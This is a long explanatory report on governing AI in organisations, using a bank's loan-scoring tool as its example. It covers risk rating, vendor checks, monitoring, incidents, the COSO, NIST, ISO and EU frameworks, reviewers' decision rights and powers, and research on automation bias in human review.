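| Changes | Risk function reviews each new version or cut-off before use | IT department accepts routine updates |

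The bank has to decide how to combine the three ratings. If it counts low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3 and takes the average, the loan tool scores 2.7 and the email assistant 1.7. The email assistant would be close to medium only because its technology is complicated. Averaging can also make a dangerous system look moderate, as heat-map scores can. Suppose a simple program detects possible fraud and freezes the customers' accounts, and a clerk reviews some of the cases afterwards. Its high impact, low complexity and medium reliance would average 2, even though a wrongly frozen account can leave a family unable to buy food.

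It therefore seems better to base the overall rating mainly on impact. The bank can then use complexity to decide how thoroughly to test the system, and reliance to decide how closely people should supervise it.

According to Mondaq, the draft also covered both inherent and residual materiality, meaning the ratings before and after controls. If a loan officer reviewed every refusal, reliance on the tool would fall from high to medium, and its residual rating might fall too. The head of lending may be tempted to lower the rating this way, because adding a reviewer is easier than improving the tool. The risk function should accept the lower rating only with evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes. Until then, it should use the inherent rating to decide how much testing the tool gets.

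Ratings also go out of date when people change how they use a tool. If loan officers start using the email assistant to write letters explaining why the bank refused a loan, a plausible but false reason could mislead the applicant and break the law. This new use has a high impact, so it needs its own entry and tests even though the assistant hasn't changed. At this stage, the risk function records the rating and the reasons for it, so that someone can later see which assumption no longer holds.

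### Approval and the assessment of vendors

Before approving the loan tool, the bank has to find out whether it works. The vendor has most of the information and an interest in a sale. The Straits Times reports that institutions should assess factors such as the model's transparency, how well they can explain its results, and contingency plans for unexpected behaviour. A useful set of questions for the vendor would include:

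- What data did you train the tool on, and how similar were those people to our applicants?
- How often was it wrong, and for which groups?
- Will you tell us before you change the model, and can we keep the old version while we test the new one?
- Which other companies process our applicants' data?
- Can we get our records out if we leave?

Some vendors will refuse to answer the question about training data. Lianhe Zaobao reports that an institution should then put compensating controls in place, meaning its own measures to make up for what the vendor can't or won't provide. Here the bank could run the tool on 5,000 old applications and compare its predictions with actual repayments. But it can do this only for applicants it lent to, because it doesn't know whether those it turned away would have repaid.

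The bank can then run an eight-week trial in which the tool scores new applications while the loan officers decide without seeing its scores. The scores don't affect any applicant, and the bank can later review the cases where the officers and the tool disagreed.

The head of lending then decides whether to go ahead, and the risk function can block her. If the tool goes ahead, the bank records the test results, any objections and the limits on the approval. Those limits might allow the tool to screen personal loans of up to $20,000 but not mortgages. For a tool with such a high rating, the record should also name the people who can reverse or stop its decisions.

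### Controls, and the settings that matter

Many of the loan tool's controls are ordinary ones, such as limiting who can use it and checking that the income on the form matches the applicant's payslip. But AI tools also have seemingly minor settings that can change thousands of decisions.

COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI treats prompts and thresholds as controlled settings. A prompt is the written instruction staff give a generative model, and a threshold is the value at which a system's decision changes. Nobody can change either without permission, a test and a record of the old and new versions. This approach suits predictive models equally well.

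Suppose the loan tool refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 20%. After a bad quarter, a manager lowers the cut-off to 15%, and the share of applicants refused rises from 15% to 22%, or 2,800 more people a year. The vendor's software hasn't changed, so a control that only reviews new versions would miss this. Changing a generative tool's prompt raises the same problem. If someone adds "be cautious about irregular income" to the prompt of a tool that summarises applications, self-employed applicants may start to look worse in every summary.

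The lending team keeps a log of these settings and uses only the approved ones. The risk function decides which changes need its review and compares the log with the live system from time to time.

### Monitoring

Each month the lending team reports how many people the tool refused, how many borrowers are late with payments, how many applicants complained and whether the results differ between groups. The risk function sets the levels that require action and checks some of the figures itself.

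Banks often use the population stability index to watch for changes in the scores. It compares the share of applicants in each score band at the time of testing, *e*, with the share now, *a*. For each band, the bank calculates (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*), where ln is the natural logarithm, then adds up the results. By convention, many teams treat a total below 0.1 as nothing to worry about and one above 0.25 as a serious change.

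Suppose the loan tool's three groups were 50%, 35% and 15% of applicants at launch and are now 40%, 35% and 25%. The fast-track group contributes (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.80), or about 0.022. The group that goes to loan officers contributes nothing, because its share hasn't changed. The refused group contributes (0.25 − 0.15) × ln(1.67), or about 0.051. The total is 0.073, which is below the usual warning level, although the share of applicants refused has risen by two-thirds. Banks usually use about ten score bands instead of three, but the index can still stay below the warning level when outcomes for customers change a lot. The risk function should therefore set a separate limit on refusals.

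Late payments have a different weakness as an indicator. They show when the tool has approved people who can't repay, but not when it has refused people who would have repaid. A tool that becomes too strict can appear to perform very well, because fewer of its borrowers default.

The bank can find out whether the tool is refusing people who would repay by lending to a small random sample of those just below the cut-off. If it lends to 200 of them, a quarter default and each default costs $3,000, it loses $150,000, less the interest that the others pay. If only a tenth default, the tool has been turning away good customers, and the bank can estimate how many. Whether the test is worth the money depends on the bank, but without something like it the bank has little evidence about the people it refuses. The records at this stage are the monthly reports and a note of what the bank did each time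 a figure crossed its limit.

### Changes

The loan tool will change while the bank uses it, and the vendor may make some of the changes without telling the bank. One inexpensive check is to run the same 500 old applications through the tool every week. A predictive model should give each one the same score every time, so a different score means the model or its settings have changed. The output of generative tools can vary between runs even when nobody has changed them, so the bank has to compare their error rates over many cases instead.

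The head of lending reports planned changes, and the risk function decides how much of the approval process the bank must repeat for each one. If the vendor fixes a spelling mistake on a screen, an entry in the log is enough. A new version of the model needs new tests. If the head of lending wants to use the scores to set interest rates, that is a new use and goes back to the request stage. The log of versions and settings should let the bank work out later exactly what produced a given refusal.

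### Incidents

Suppose the payroll data supplier changes its file format, and the tool starts to read some people's income as zero. Over nine days it rejects 140 applicants who may have qualified. A loan officer notices the problem after two nurses from the same hospital complain.

The lending team suspends the automatic refusals and goes back to deciding by hand. It then finds the 140 applicants, reconsiders their applications and tells them what happened, because repairing the data feed would not change the decisions already made. The risk function rates how serious the incident is, informs senior management and decides with the lawyers whether the bank must tell a regulator. It also searches the inventory for other systems that use the same payroll data, which would be hard to do quickly if the bank had no inventory.

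According to The Straits Times, MAS makes the board and senior management responsible for setting up clear internal processes for reporting AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system to inform the provider and then the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a loan tool that discriminates could qualify even if it never crashes.

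The incident report records what happened, who was harmed, how long the bank took to notice and what it changed. It should also cover near misses, such as a faulty file that someone caught before the tool used it. If a bank cuts managers' bonuses for each incident, people will report fewer incidents, whether or not fewer occur. It is better to measure how quickly people report incidents.

### Retirement

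After some years the vendor stops supporting the tool, or the bank finds a better one. The lending team switches it off, removes the staff accounts and makes sure there are enough people or another tested system to handle the applications. The risk function asks who else was using the scores. For example, the marketing team might have been copying them into its own database to choose whom to send offers to. Those copies would remain after the tool was gone, and the bank would keep choosing customers using increasingly outdated scores.

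The vendor should return or delete the applicants' data and confirm this in writing. The bank keeps its own records of the decisions, and enough documentation to explain them, for as long as an applicant could bring a complaint. It also keeps the tool's inventory entry, marked as retired, with the reason. If another department proposes a similar tool in three years, it can look up what went wrong with this one.

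### COSO, NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

An organisation outside Singapore, or outside finance, can take the same steps from other frameworks, which differ mainly in where they start.

COSO's 2026 guidance starts by sorting generative AI systems into eight types of capability, including extracting data from documents, combining data from several sources, reconciling accounts and running multi-step tasks. An accounts department can then match its controls to the ways each type fails. A tool that extracts figures from invoices mainly needs someone to compare the figures with the originals, while one that carries out tasks also needs limits on what it may do. Accountants and auditors who know COSO's internal control framework will find much of the guidance familiar. It is less helpful for questions such as whether a hospital should use AI to decide which patients to see first.

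The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is broader and is meant for organisations of any kind. It divides the work into four functions. "Map" means working out what the system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" means testing and tracking its risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. "Govern" covers the policies, roles and culture that the other three depend on. For the loan tool, mapping would make the bank think about the applicants it refuses, who are easy to forget because they never become customers. NIST also publishes a supplement on generative AI. The framework is free but quite general, so a bank that adopted it would still have to choose its own limits and tests.

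ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must assess how its AI systems could affect people and society, and explain which of the standard's controls it applies and which it leaves out. An outside auditor can certify that it meets the requirements. A vendor's certificate gives the bank some evidence that the vendor manages AI in an orderly way, but it doesn't certify that the loan tool is accurate. The bank should also check which parts of the vendor's business the certificate covers.

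All three are voluntary, and so is the MindForge toolkit. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, released 12 non-binding practices for adopting AI in October 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *From Principles To Practice* (2026). A voluntary standard can become compulsory for a company if a customer writes it into a contract.

The EU AI Act, which is binding, treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with the main duties applying from 2 December 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A lender will have to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act leaves fraud detection out of this category, so a bank's credit-scoring and fraud-detection tools can face very different legal duties.

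### Slower work and workarounds

Many people who have waited for an approval will object that this paperwork slows useful work. ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, supported MAS's aims but warned that its draft could duplicate firms' existing processes, impose unnecessary burdens and hold back innovation. Delays also tempt staff to use unapproved tools, so a slow process can leave the bank knowing less about its AI than before.

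The usual reply is proportionality, which means giving low-risk uses a lighter review, and it works fairly well in theory. Suppose the bank receives 300 requests a year and gives each one a full review that takes ten working days. It would need 3,000 days of work, or almost 14 full-time staff. If 240 of the requests are low-risk and take an hour each to review, and only the other 60 get a full review, the total falls to about 630 days, which three people could handle. MAS's position on emails and meeting notes allows this kind of shortcut.

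But proportionality depends on honest ratings. Once managers learn that a low rating saves them weeks, they will describe more of their requests as low-risk. The risk function can discourage this by checking perhaps 20 of the 240 low-risk uses each year to see whether staff use the tools as the requests described. Quick approval also won't stop staff from using unapproved tools if the approved writing assistant is much worse than a free one, so the bank has to offer tools that people want to use.

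The high-risk reviews will still be slow, and delay isn't always the safe choice. If the loan tool is fairer than the loan officers, each month of review means another month of worse decisions for applicants. The risk function should therefore have a deadline for each review, and the chief risk officer should have to explain any it misses.

### Evidence that the frameworks reduce harm

There is very little evidence that any of these frameworks reduces harm. No published study appears to compare customers' outcomes at organisations that follow COSO, NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or MAS's guidelines with outcomes at similar organisations that don't. MAS based its work on a review of banks' practices and on discussions with the industry. Such sources can show what careful banks do, but not whether their customers suffer fewer wrong decisions as a result.

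Counting incidents won't settle the question either. A bank that starts to monitor its loan tool properly will find errors it used to miss, so its incident count may rise even as its decisions improve. Banks that adopt a framework early may also have been better run to begin with.

For now, the case for these processes rests on how they work. A bank can't search for every system that uses a faulty data feed without a list of its systems, and it can't reconsider 140 applications without a record of them. This is a good reason to keep an inventory and a log, but a weaker reason for any other forms a committee might add.

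An organisation can collect better evidence itself by recording error rates before and after it introduces a control. If it has several branches, it can introduce the control in half of them first and compare the results. Singapore's timetable could also help researchers, because they can still measure outcomes before the 2028 deadline. But all its financial institutions face the same dates, so researchers will have no comparable exempt group within the country.

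## Which decisions need a person, and with what powers?

The approval record for the bank's loan tool should name the people who can reverse or stop its decisions. The phrase "human in the loop" only means that a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. A loan officer who approves every refusal may have no power to switch the tool off, and that power may belong to an executive who never reads an application. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion article about US government agencies, argues that a human reviewer isn't enough, and that someone must also have the power to suspend the system and accept responsibility when things go wrong.

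### Four separate decisions

The bank has to decide whether to put the tool into use, whether to accept a single output, whether to change the tool's thresholds, and whether to stop it. These decisions take different knowledge. A loan officer needs to know the applicant's income and debts to judge one refusal. Choosing between a 20% and a 15% cut-off requires knowing how the scores of 40,000 applicants are spread and what losses the board will accept, and a loan officer who reads thirty applications a day doesn't see that information.

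A decision right is the formal authority to take, approve, reverse or stop a decision. The table shows one way to allocate these rights, assuming the bank now has a loan officer read every application the tool would refuse.

| Decision | Who takes it | Who must approve it | Who can reverse it | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the tool into use | Head of lending | Nobody, but the risk function can block it | Head of lending or chief risk officer | Chief executive |
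| Accept or reject one proposed refusal | Loan officer | Nobody, unless the loan exceeds the officer's own lending limit | Senior loan officer who did not handle the application | Head of lending |
| Change the cut-off | Head of lending | Risk function, after a test on past applications | Either of them can restore the old cut-off at once | Chief executive |
| Stop the tool | Head of lending or chief risk officer, either one alone | Nobody | Chief executive decides whether to restart it | Board |

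One person can stop the tool, but changing its cut-off takes two, because delay is more dangerous when something has gone wrong. During the payroll incident, each day's delay caused more faulty rejections, whereas an unnecessary stop would only have added some manual work.

Other organisations can't stop so easily. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, uses air traffic control as an example. Controllers may ignore an AI recommendation immediately or disable a malfunctioning system, but they can't stop aircraft in mid-air while somebody investigates. The right to stop a system is therefore of little use unless there is a plan for doing the work without it.

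Gaube and colleagues also work through a hiring example, in which AI scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager can ignore a score and assess the applicant herself. A technician who watches the results for all applicants can stop the scoring, and so can a compliance officer who suspects discrimination. The manager may see two odd scores without suspecting a problem, while the technician can see a pattern across hundreds of applicants without watching an interview, so they need a way to report to each other. When the researchers wrote down who did what, they noticed that responsibility could become unclear between two designated overseers, with each leaving a problem to the other.

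It is also useful to be able to restrict where a system is used, which falls between overriding one output and stopping the system. In the framework's radiology example, a radiologist can correct the AI's reading of one scan, a committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions. The bank could similarly keep using its tool for salaried applicants while it investigates errors affecting self-employed applicants. Without this option, the head of lending might tolerate a known fault to avoid losing the whole tool.

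### In the loop, on the loop and in command

A human in the loop approves each output in advance, while a human on the loop lets the AI act, monitors it and can intervene. A human in command has final authority over what the system is for and whether it should run. In the table above, the loan officer is in the loop, and the head of lending and the chief risk officer are in command.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends a human in the loop for high- and medium-risk systems and a human on the loop for low-risk ones. It treats human command as accountability at the level of governance, but one of its examples is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. That role is hard to distinguish from being in the loop, so it is clearer to reserve "in command" for authority over the system as a whole.

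The right form of oversight depends on how practical it is for a person to approve each action, as well as on the risk. A factory robot can badly injure a worker in a fraction of a second, but nobody could approve each of its movements, so the workers need a stop button. A routine email to a customer is much less dangerous, but it makes sense to have someone approve it because an employee has to press "send" anyway.

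It also matters whether a person can intervene before harm is done. Kandikatla and Radeljić say financial fraud detection suits a human on the loop. This works if the system only marks suspicious payments for a clerk to examine. If it also freezes accounts immediately, a customer whose account is frozen by mistake has to wait for the clerk. The bank could shorten the wait by having staff on duty in the evening, or let the system block only the suspicious payment and leave the account open. Timely intervention is harder with AI agents because they can take many steps before anybody checks.

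### What makes a reviewer's power real

The most careful account of when oversight works comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The authors come from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

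- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do and what would follow.
- **Self-control:** she can choose a course of action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

In practice, these conditions mean that a loan officer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough time, and freedom from pressure to agree.

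A person can have a button for changing the outcome without having the power to change it. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option", and their examples include a broken stop button. At the bank, the loan officer might click "disagree" after the software has already emailed the refusal. The bank can check for this by overriding a few test cases and following each one through to the letter that the applicant would receive.

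To have access to the facts, an officer needs to see the application itself and know where the tool tends to go wrong. If she sees only a predicted risk of 23% and a cut-off of 20%, all she can do is compare the two numbers, which the software has already done. Gaube and colleagues add that a warning must be noticeable and that the reviewer must be able to interpret it. A tired reader may miss a zero in the income field on page four of a form, even though the information is available. It also helps if the officer can get information the tool didn't have, for example by phoning an applicant's new employer.

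The bank can calculate before the launch whether reviewers will have enough time. Reading 6,000 proposed refusals a year at 15 minutes each takes 1,500 hours, or most of one full-time job. An officer with one spare hour each working day would have about 230 hours a year, or a little over two minutes per applicant. That might be enough to spot a missing payslip but not to check whether the debts add up. Sterz and colleagues point out that extreme time pressure can also remove the power to act, if the chance to override passes before the reviewer can respond.

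A reviewer's other duties often create pressure to agree with the AI. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a human resources manager has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking. She can't do both if the only remedy is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. Productivity targets have a similar effect when they reward people for accepting outputs quickly. The bank could give reviewers a target for the quality of their decisions and exclude them from the bonus scheme for loan volumes.

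Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions may make them more attentive. But Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output pass because she can't think of a good enough explanation. Requiring one click to agree but a page of text to disagree encourages her to agree. A fairer rule would ask for a sentence of explanation in either case.

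An officer who sees a "high risk" score before she reviews an application tends to notice the facts that fit it. The bank could have her record her own view before showing her the score. This appears to reduce the effect, but it takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, so it is easier to justify for refusals than for every application.

Even a willing reviewer's mind will wander if the job is dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to the design of the job and recommends stimulating work and autonomy for reviewers. The bank might therefore mix reviews with ordinary lending work instead of having one person read refusals all day.

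These four conditions are a conceptual argument, so an organisation can use them to decide what to look for, but they don't establish how many errors a reviewer who meets them will catch. The experimental support is indirect. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than those who had one. This suggests that people notice when they have no real choice, but it doesn't show whether having one would have made them better at preventing crashes.

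Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard the result and report the problem to the provider, while a person supervising a factory robot needs to be able to stop it.

### Where to place a review

No organisation can carefully review everything, so it has to choose what to review. For generative AI, COSO advises considering how much harm an error could do, how fast the harm could spread and how hard the error would be to detect. A broader set of criteria would include severity, reversibility, uncertainty, the effect on people's rights, and speed of spread. The table applies them to three common uses.

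| | Loan refusal | Marketing draft | Invoice match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High for the applicant | Usually low, higher if the draft reveals something confidential | Depends on the amount |
| Reversibility | Partial: the bank can reconsider, but the applicant may have lost a purchase or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate | Easy before sending, almost impossible afterwards | Easy until the company pays |
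| Uncertainty | Highest near the cut-off and where data are missing | Hard to measure | Low for most invoices, high for unusual ones |
| Effect on rights | High, including possible discrimination | Usually low | Usually none |
| Speed of spread | A wrong setting affects every later applicant | One campaign can reach thousands of people at once | The same mistake repeats for every invoice in that format |

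A person needs to review the loan refusal before the letter goes out. The case for reviewing the tool's approvals is weaker, because a wrong approval mostly costs the bank money, a risk it chose to take, while a wrong refusal harms an applicant who had no say in the matter. Someone who gets a loan she can't repay also suffers, but a bank with limited review hours should use most of them on refusals.

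The reviewer should check the marketing draft just before it leaves the company. COSO describes a case in which an AI assistant's draft emails revealed unreleased product plans, and the organisation responded by blocking external sharing of drafts until a person had reviewed them. Drafts that stay inside the company don't need a formal check.

The invoice match is the best candidate for automation. An accountant can reverse a wrong entry in the ledger, but money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover. The company could therefore let the software record ordinary matches and put the stricter check before payment. Whether a mistake can be undone often depends on the step rather than the task, and the most efficient place for a review is usually just before the first step that is hard to undo.

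The organisation cannot tell from any of the criteria whether a reviewer would improve the decision. Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that companies often buy AI because they expect it to do better than human experts, and then ask those same experts to correct it. Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the loan officers work from the same form as the tool and have never been more accurate, the bank will gain more from better data or an easier appeal than from an officer's sign-off.

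### Approving a match and redoing it

A person can approve an AI output without checking anything. COSO makes this visible by distinguishing when a company relies on AI, although it defines reliance only for controls over financial reporting. Under that definition, a company relies on AI when its managers depend on the AI's output as part of the evidence that such a control works.

In COSO's example of reliance on AI, the AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the posting using only what the AI shows her. A person is in the loop, but the evidence still comes from the AI. COSO does not count it as reliance when the AI suggests matches and the person responsible for the control repeats the matching on all or a sample of the items, then documents the review.

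When a company relies on AI, it must record the prompt, the configuration and the model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If its staff redo the work, it may have less to prove. Many managers would probably say they "check" the AI's work when, in COSO's terms, they rely on it. One way to find out which they do is to ask what they would have done differently if the AI had been wrong.

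COSO may put too much trust in samples. If an accountant redoes 100 of 5,000 matches, the company still depends on the AI for the other 4,900. If 1% of all matches are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no errors. A sample with no errors is some evidence that the AI works well, but it can't show that the remaining matches are right.

Redoing all of the software's work would remove its benefit, so companies look for a rule that separates easy matches from doubtful ones. In another of COSO's examples, an AI system posts a match automatically only if its confidence is above a validated threshold and the match breaks no company policy. All other matches go to a queue with enough context for a person to review them. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company then samples the results to check they are still accurate.

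"Validated" is the important word here. A confidence score of 95 doesn't mean that 95% of such matches are right. The company has to find that out by comparing past matches with the correct answers. Suppose it processes 10,000 invoices a month and finds the following:

- 7,000 score above 95, and 0.5% of them are wrong, which makes 35 errors.
- 1,500 score between 90 and 95, and 4% of them are wrong, which makes 60 errors.
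- 1,500 score below 90 and clearly need a person.

With a threshold of 95, the software posts 35 wrong matches a month and clerks have 3,000 to review. If a manager with a backlog lowers the threshold to 90, the queue halves, but the software posts 95 wrong matches. The 60 additional errors go unreviewed even though nobody has overruled a clerk or accepted a bad output. For this reason, COSO recommends separating the authority to configure the AI from the authority to review its outputs. A limit on the invoice amount would also help, because a score of 96 is less reassuring on an invoice for $400,000 than on one for $40.

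### Quick checks or careful ones

Suppose, as an illustration, that reviewers have 500 hours to check 10,000 AI decisions, 200 of which are wrong. If they check every decision, they have 3 minutes for each. Suppose also that at that speed they catch 30% of the errors, or 60.

They could instead spend 15 minutes on each of the 2,000 riskiest decisions, which also takes 500 hours. If those decisions contain 70% of the errors, or 140, and careful reviewers catch 70% of those, they find 98, which is 38 more in the same time.

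The result depends on how well the organisation picks the risky cases. Careful reviewers find 70% of the errors in the 2,000 cases they check. The quick check finds 60 of the 200 errors, so the reviewers beat it only if their cases contain more than about 86 errors (60 ÷ 0.70), or 43% of the total. If the organisation picked the 2,000 at random, they would contain only about 20% of the errors, and the reviewers would find 28, less than half of what the quick check finds.

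The break-even share does not depend on the total number of errors. It is the catch rate of the quick check divided by that of the careful one. If spending 15 minutes on a case raised the catch rate only to 50%, the chosen cases would have to contain more than 60% of the errors. An organisation that wants to target its reviews should therefore measure both rates with its own staff.

Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, which can help identify the cases that need a person. The system gives a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. When software matches invoices to purchase orders, for example, it can go ahead if the set contains one order, but a clerk chooses if it contains two. In certain tasks, people have made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from the proposed set. The probability holds on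 average and assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, so the sets may contain the right answer less often when an invoice format changes.

Generative AI can be confidently wrong, so an organisation that uses the model's own confidence to pick cases for human review may miss the errors that most need a person. It could also use other signals, such as a large amount, a new supplier or a missing field.

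Targeting also leaves some people without any review. In the example, nobody reads 8,000 of the decisions, and 60 of those are wrong. The company may accept the cost of 60 wrongly matched invoices. But if the errors are wrongly refused loans, 60 applicants have no protection unless they complain, and they may not know they have grounds to. This is a good reason to review every refusal, even if targeting would find more errors per hour.

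The organisation should also check a random sample of the decisions it didn't select. Errors are rare among these, so a sample of 400 from the 8,000 unread decisions would contain about 3 errors if the selection worked as planned and about 6 if it were only breaking even. That difference is too small to tell the two cases apart, and the organisation may need several months of samples to do so.

### What EU law requires

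Two EU laws deal with human involvement. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people who are the subject of decisions made by a computer.

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, including amendments up to 27 July 2026). As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated recommendation when other evidence shows it to be wrong), and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

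Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend the system. A bank where nobody has the authority to stop a credit tool would struggle to comply. For the listed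 high-risk uses, such as credit and hiring, deployers must also tell people that they are subject to the system.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough, and that testing for either will be complex. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to define effective oversight. They also note a gap in Article 14, which mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. The fault in the payroll incident was in the input.

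*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams pointing to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether a bank's loan officer can reverse a refusal or has 15 minutes to read the application. The bank would have better evidence if it kept a list of named people with their powers, a record of their review hours, and a log of the outputs they changed.

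Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

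The bank's original design, in which the tool refused 6,000 people a year without anyone reading their applications, would therefore need one of these exceptions if the bank lent in the EU. Adding a person who only signs would not solve the problem. European data protection authorities, in guidelines revised in 2018, require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. These requirements are close to the first two conditions of Sterz and colleagues. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning for the AI Act take cues from the GDPR.

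The leading judgment on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it cited trade secrecy and gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court handling her case found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

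In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it calculates a person's credit score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would claim to have decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

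The judgment gives companies a reason to check what their reviewers do as well as what the procedure allows. Suppose the bank buys its scores from an agency, and its loan officers depart from them in only 5 of 6,000 proposed refusals. That might be because the scores are very good, but a court could also conclude that the bank draws strongly on them. The agency's scoring would then fall under Article 22, even though a person at the bank signed every letter.

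## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

A bank whose loan officers almost never overturn an AI tool's refusals needs to know whether the officers are missing the tool's mistakes. Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before generative AI, and researchers have since run experiments with doctors, bankers and recruiters. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can check decisions against answers that experts agree are right.

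### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI that checks software for security flaws, summarises the distinction from earlier research. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the system didn't flag. A loan officer makes an error of commission if she signs a refusal the tool recommended, although the payslip in front of her shows enough income. If the tool accepts a forged payslip and she never looks at it, she makes an error of omission.

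According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may follow wrong advice from an AI system because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

Deferring to the tool can even be reasonable. Suppose the loan tool gets 1% of cases wrong, an officer working alone gets 5% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they would disagree about 59 times, and the officer would be right in only 9 or 10 of those. If she knew this, she might side with the tool every time and so catch none of its errors. She can improve on the tool's decisions only if she has information it lacks or can tell which of the 59 cases it got wrong.

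Reviewers also struggle to stay attentive when errors are rare. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. A more accurate tool makes this worse. An officer who reads thirty applications a day will see an error about every three days if 1% of the tool's outputs are wrong, but only about every seven weeks if 0.1% are.

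Generative AI also produces fluently written errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee family doctors in Germany, some participants said persuasive wording could cause bias, and three said an AI answer had nearly influenced them too much. Interviews can't show how often this happens, and people may not notice when it does.

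AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, can make errors that a reviewer could easily miss. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial products wrote about the same 142 consultations. Even after the researchers set aside invented identities and dates, which a patient's record would have supplied, 24.8% of the notes had at least one error that survived checking by two AI models. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A tired doctor could easily read past a normal-looking examination paragraph. An allergy that the software left out is also easy to miss, since there is no wrong sentence to notice.

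The volume of AI output can also burden reviewers. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% of messages that nobody answered. They used 19.4% of the drafts, so the rest only gave them more to read. The drafts that staff use can also be slow to correct. Researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors concluded that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one from scratch, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

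### What happened when professionals reviewed AI

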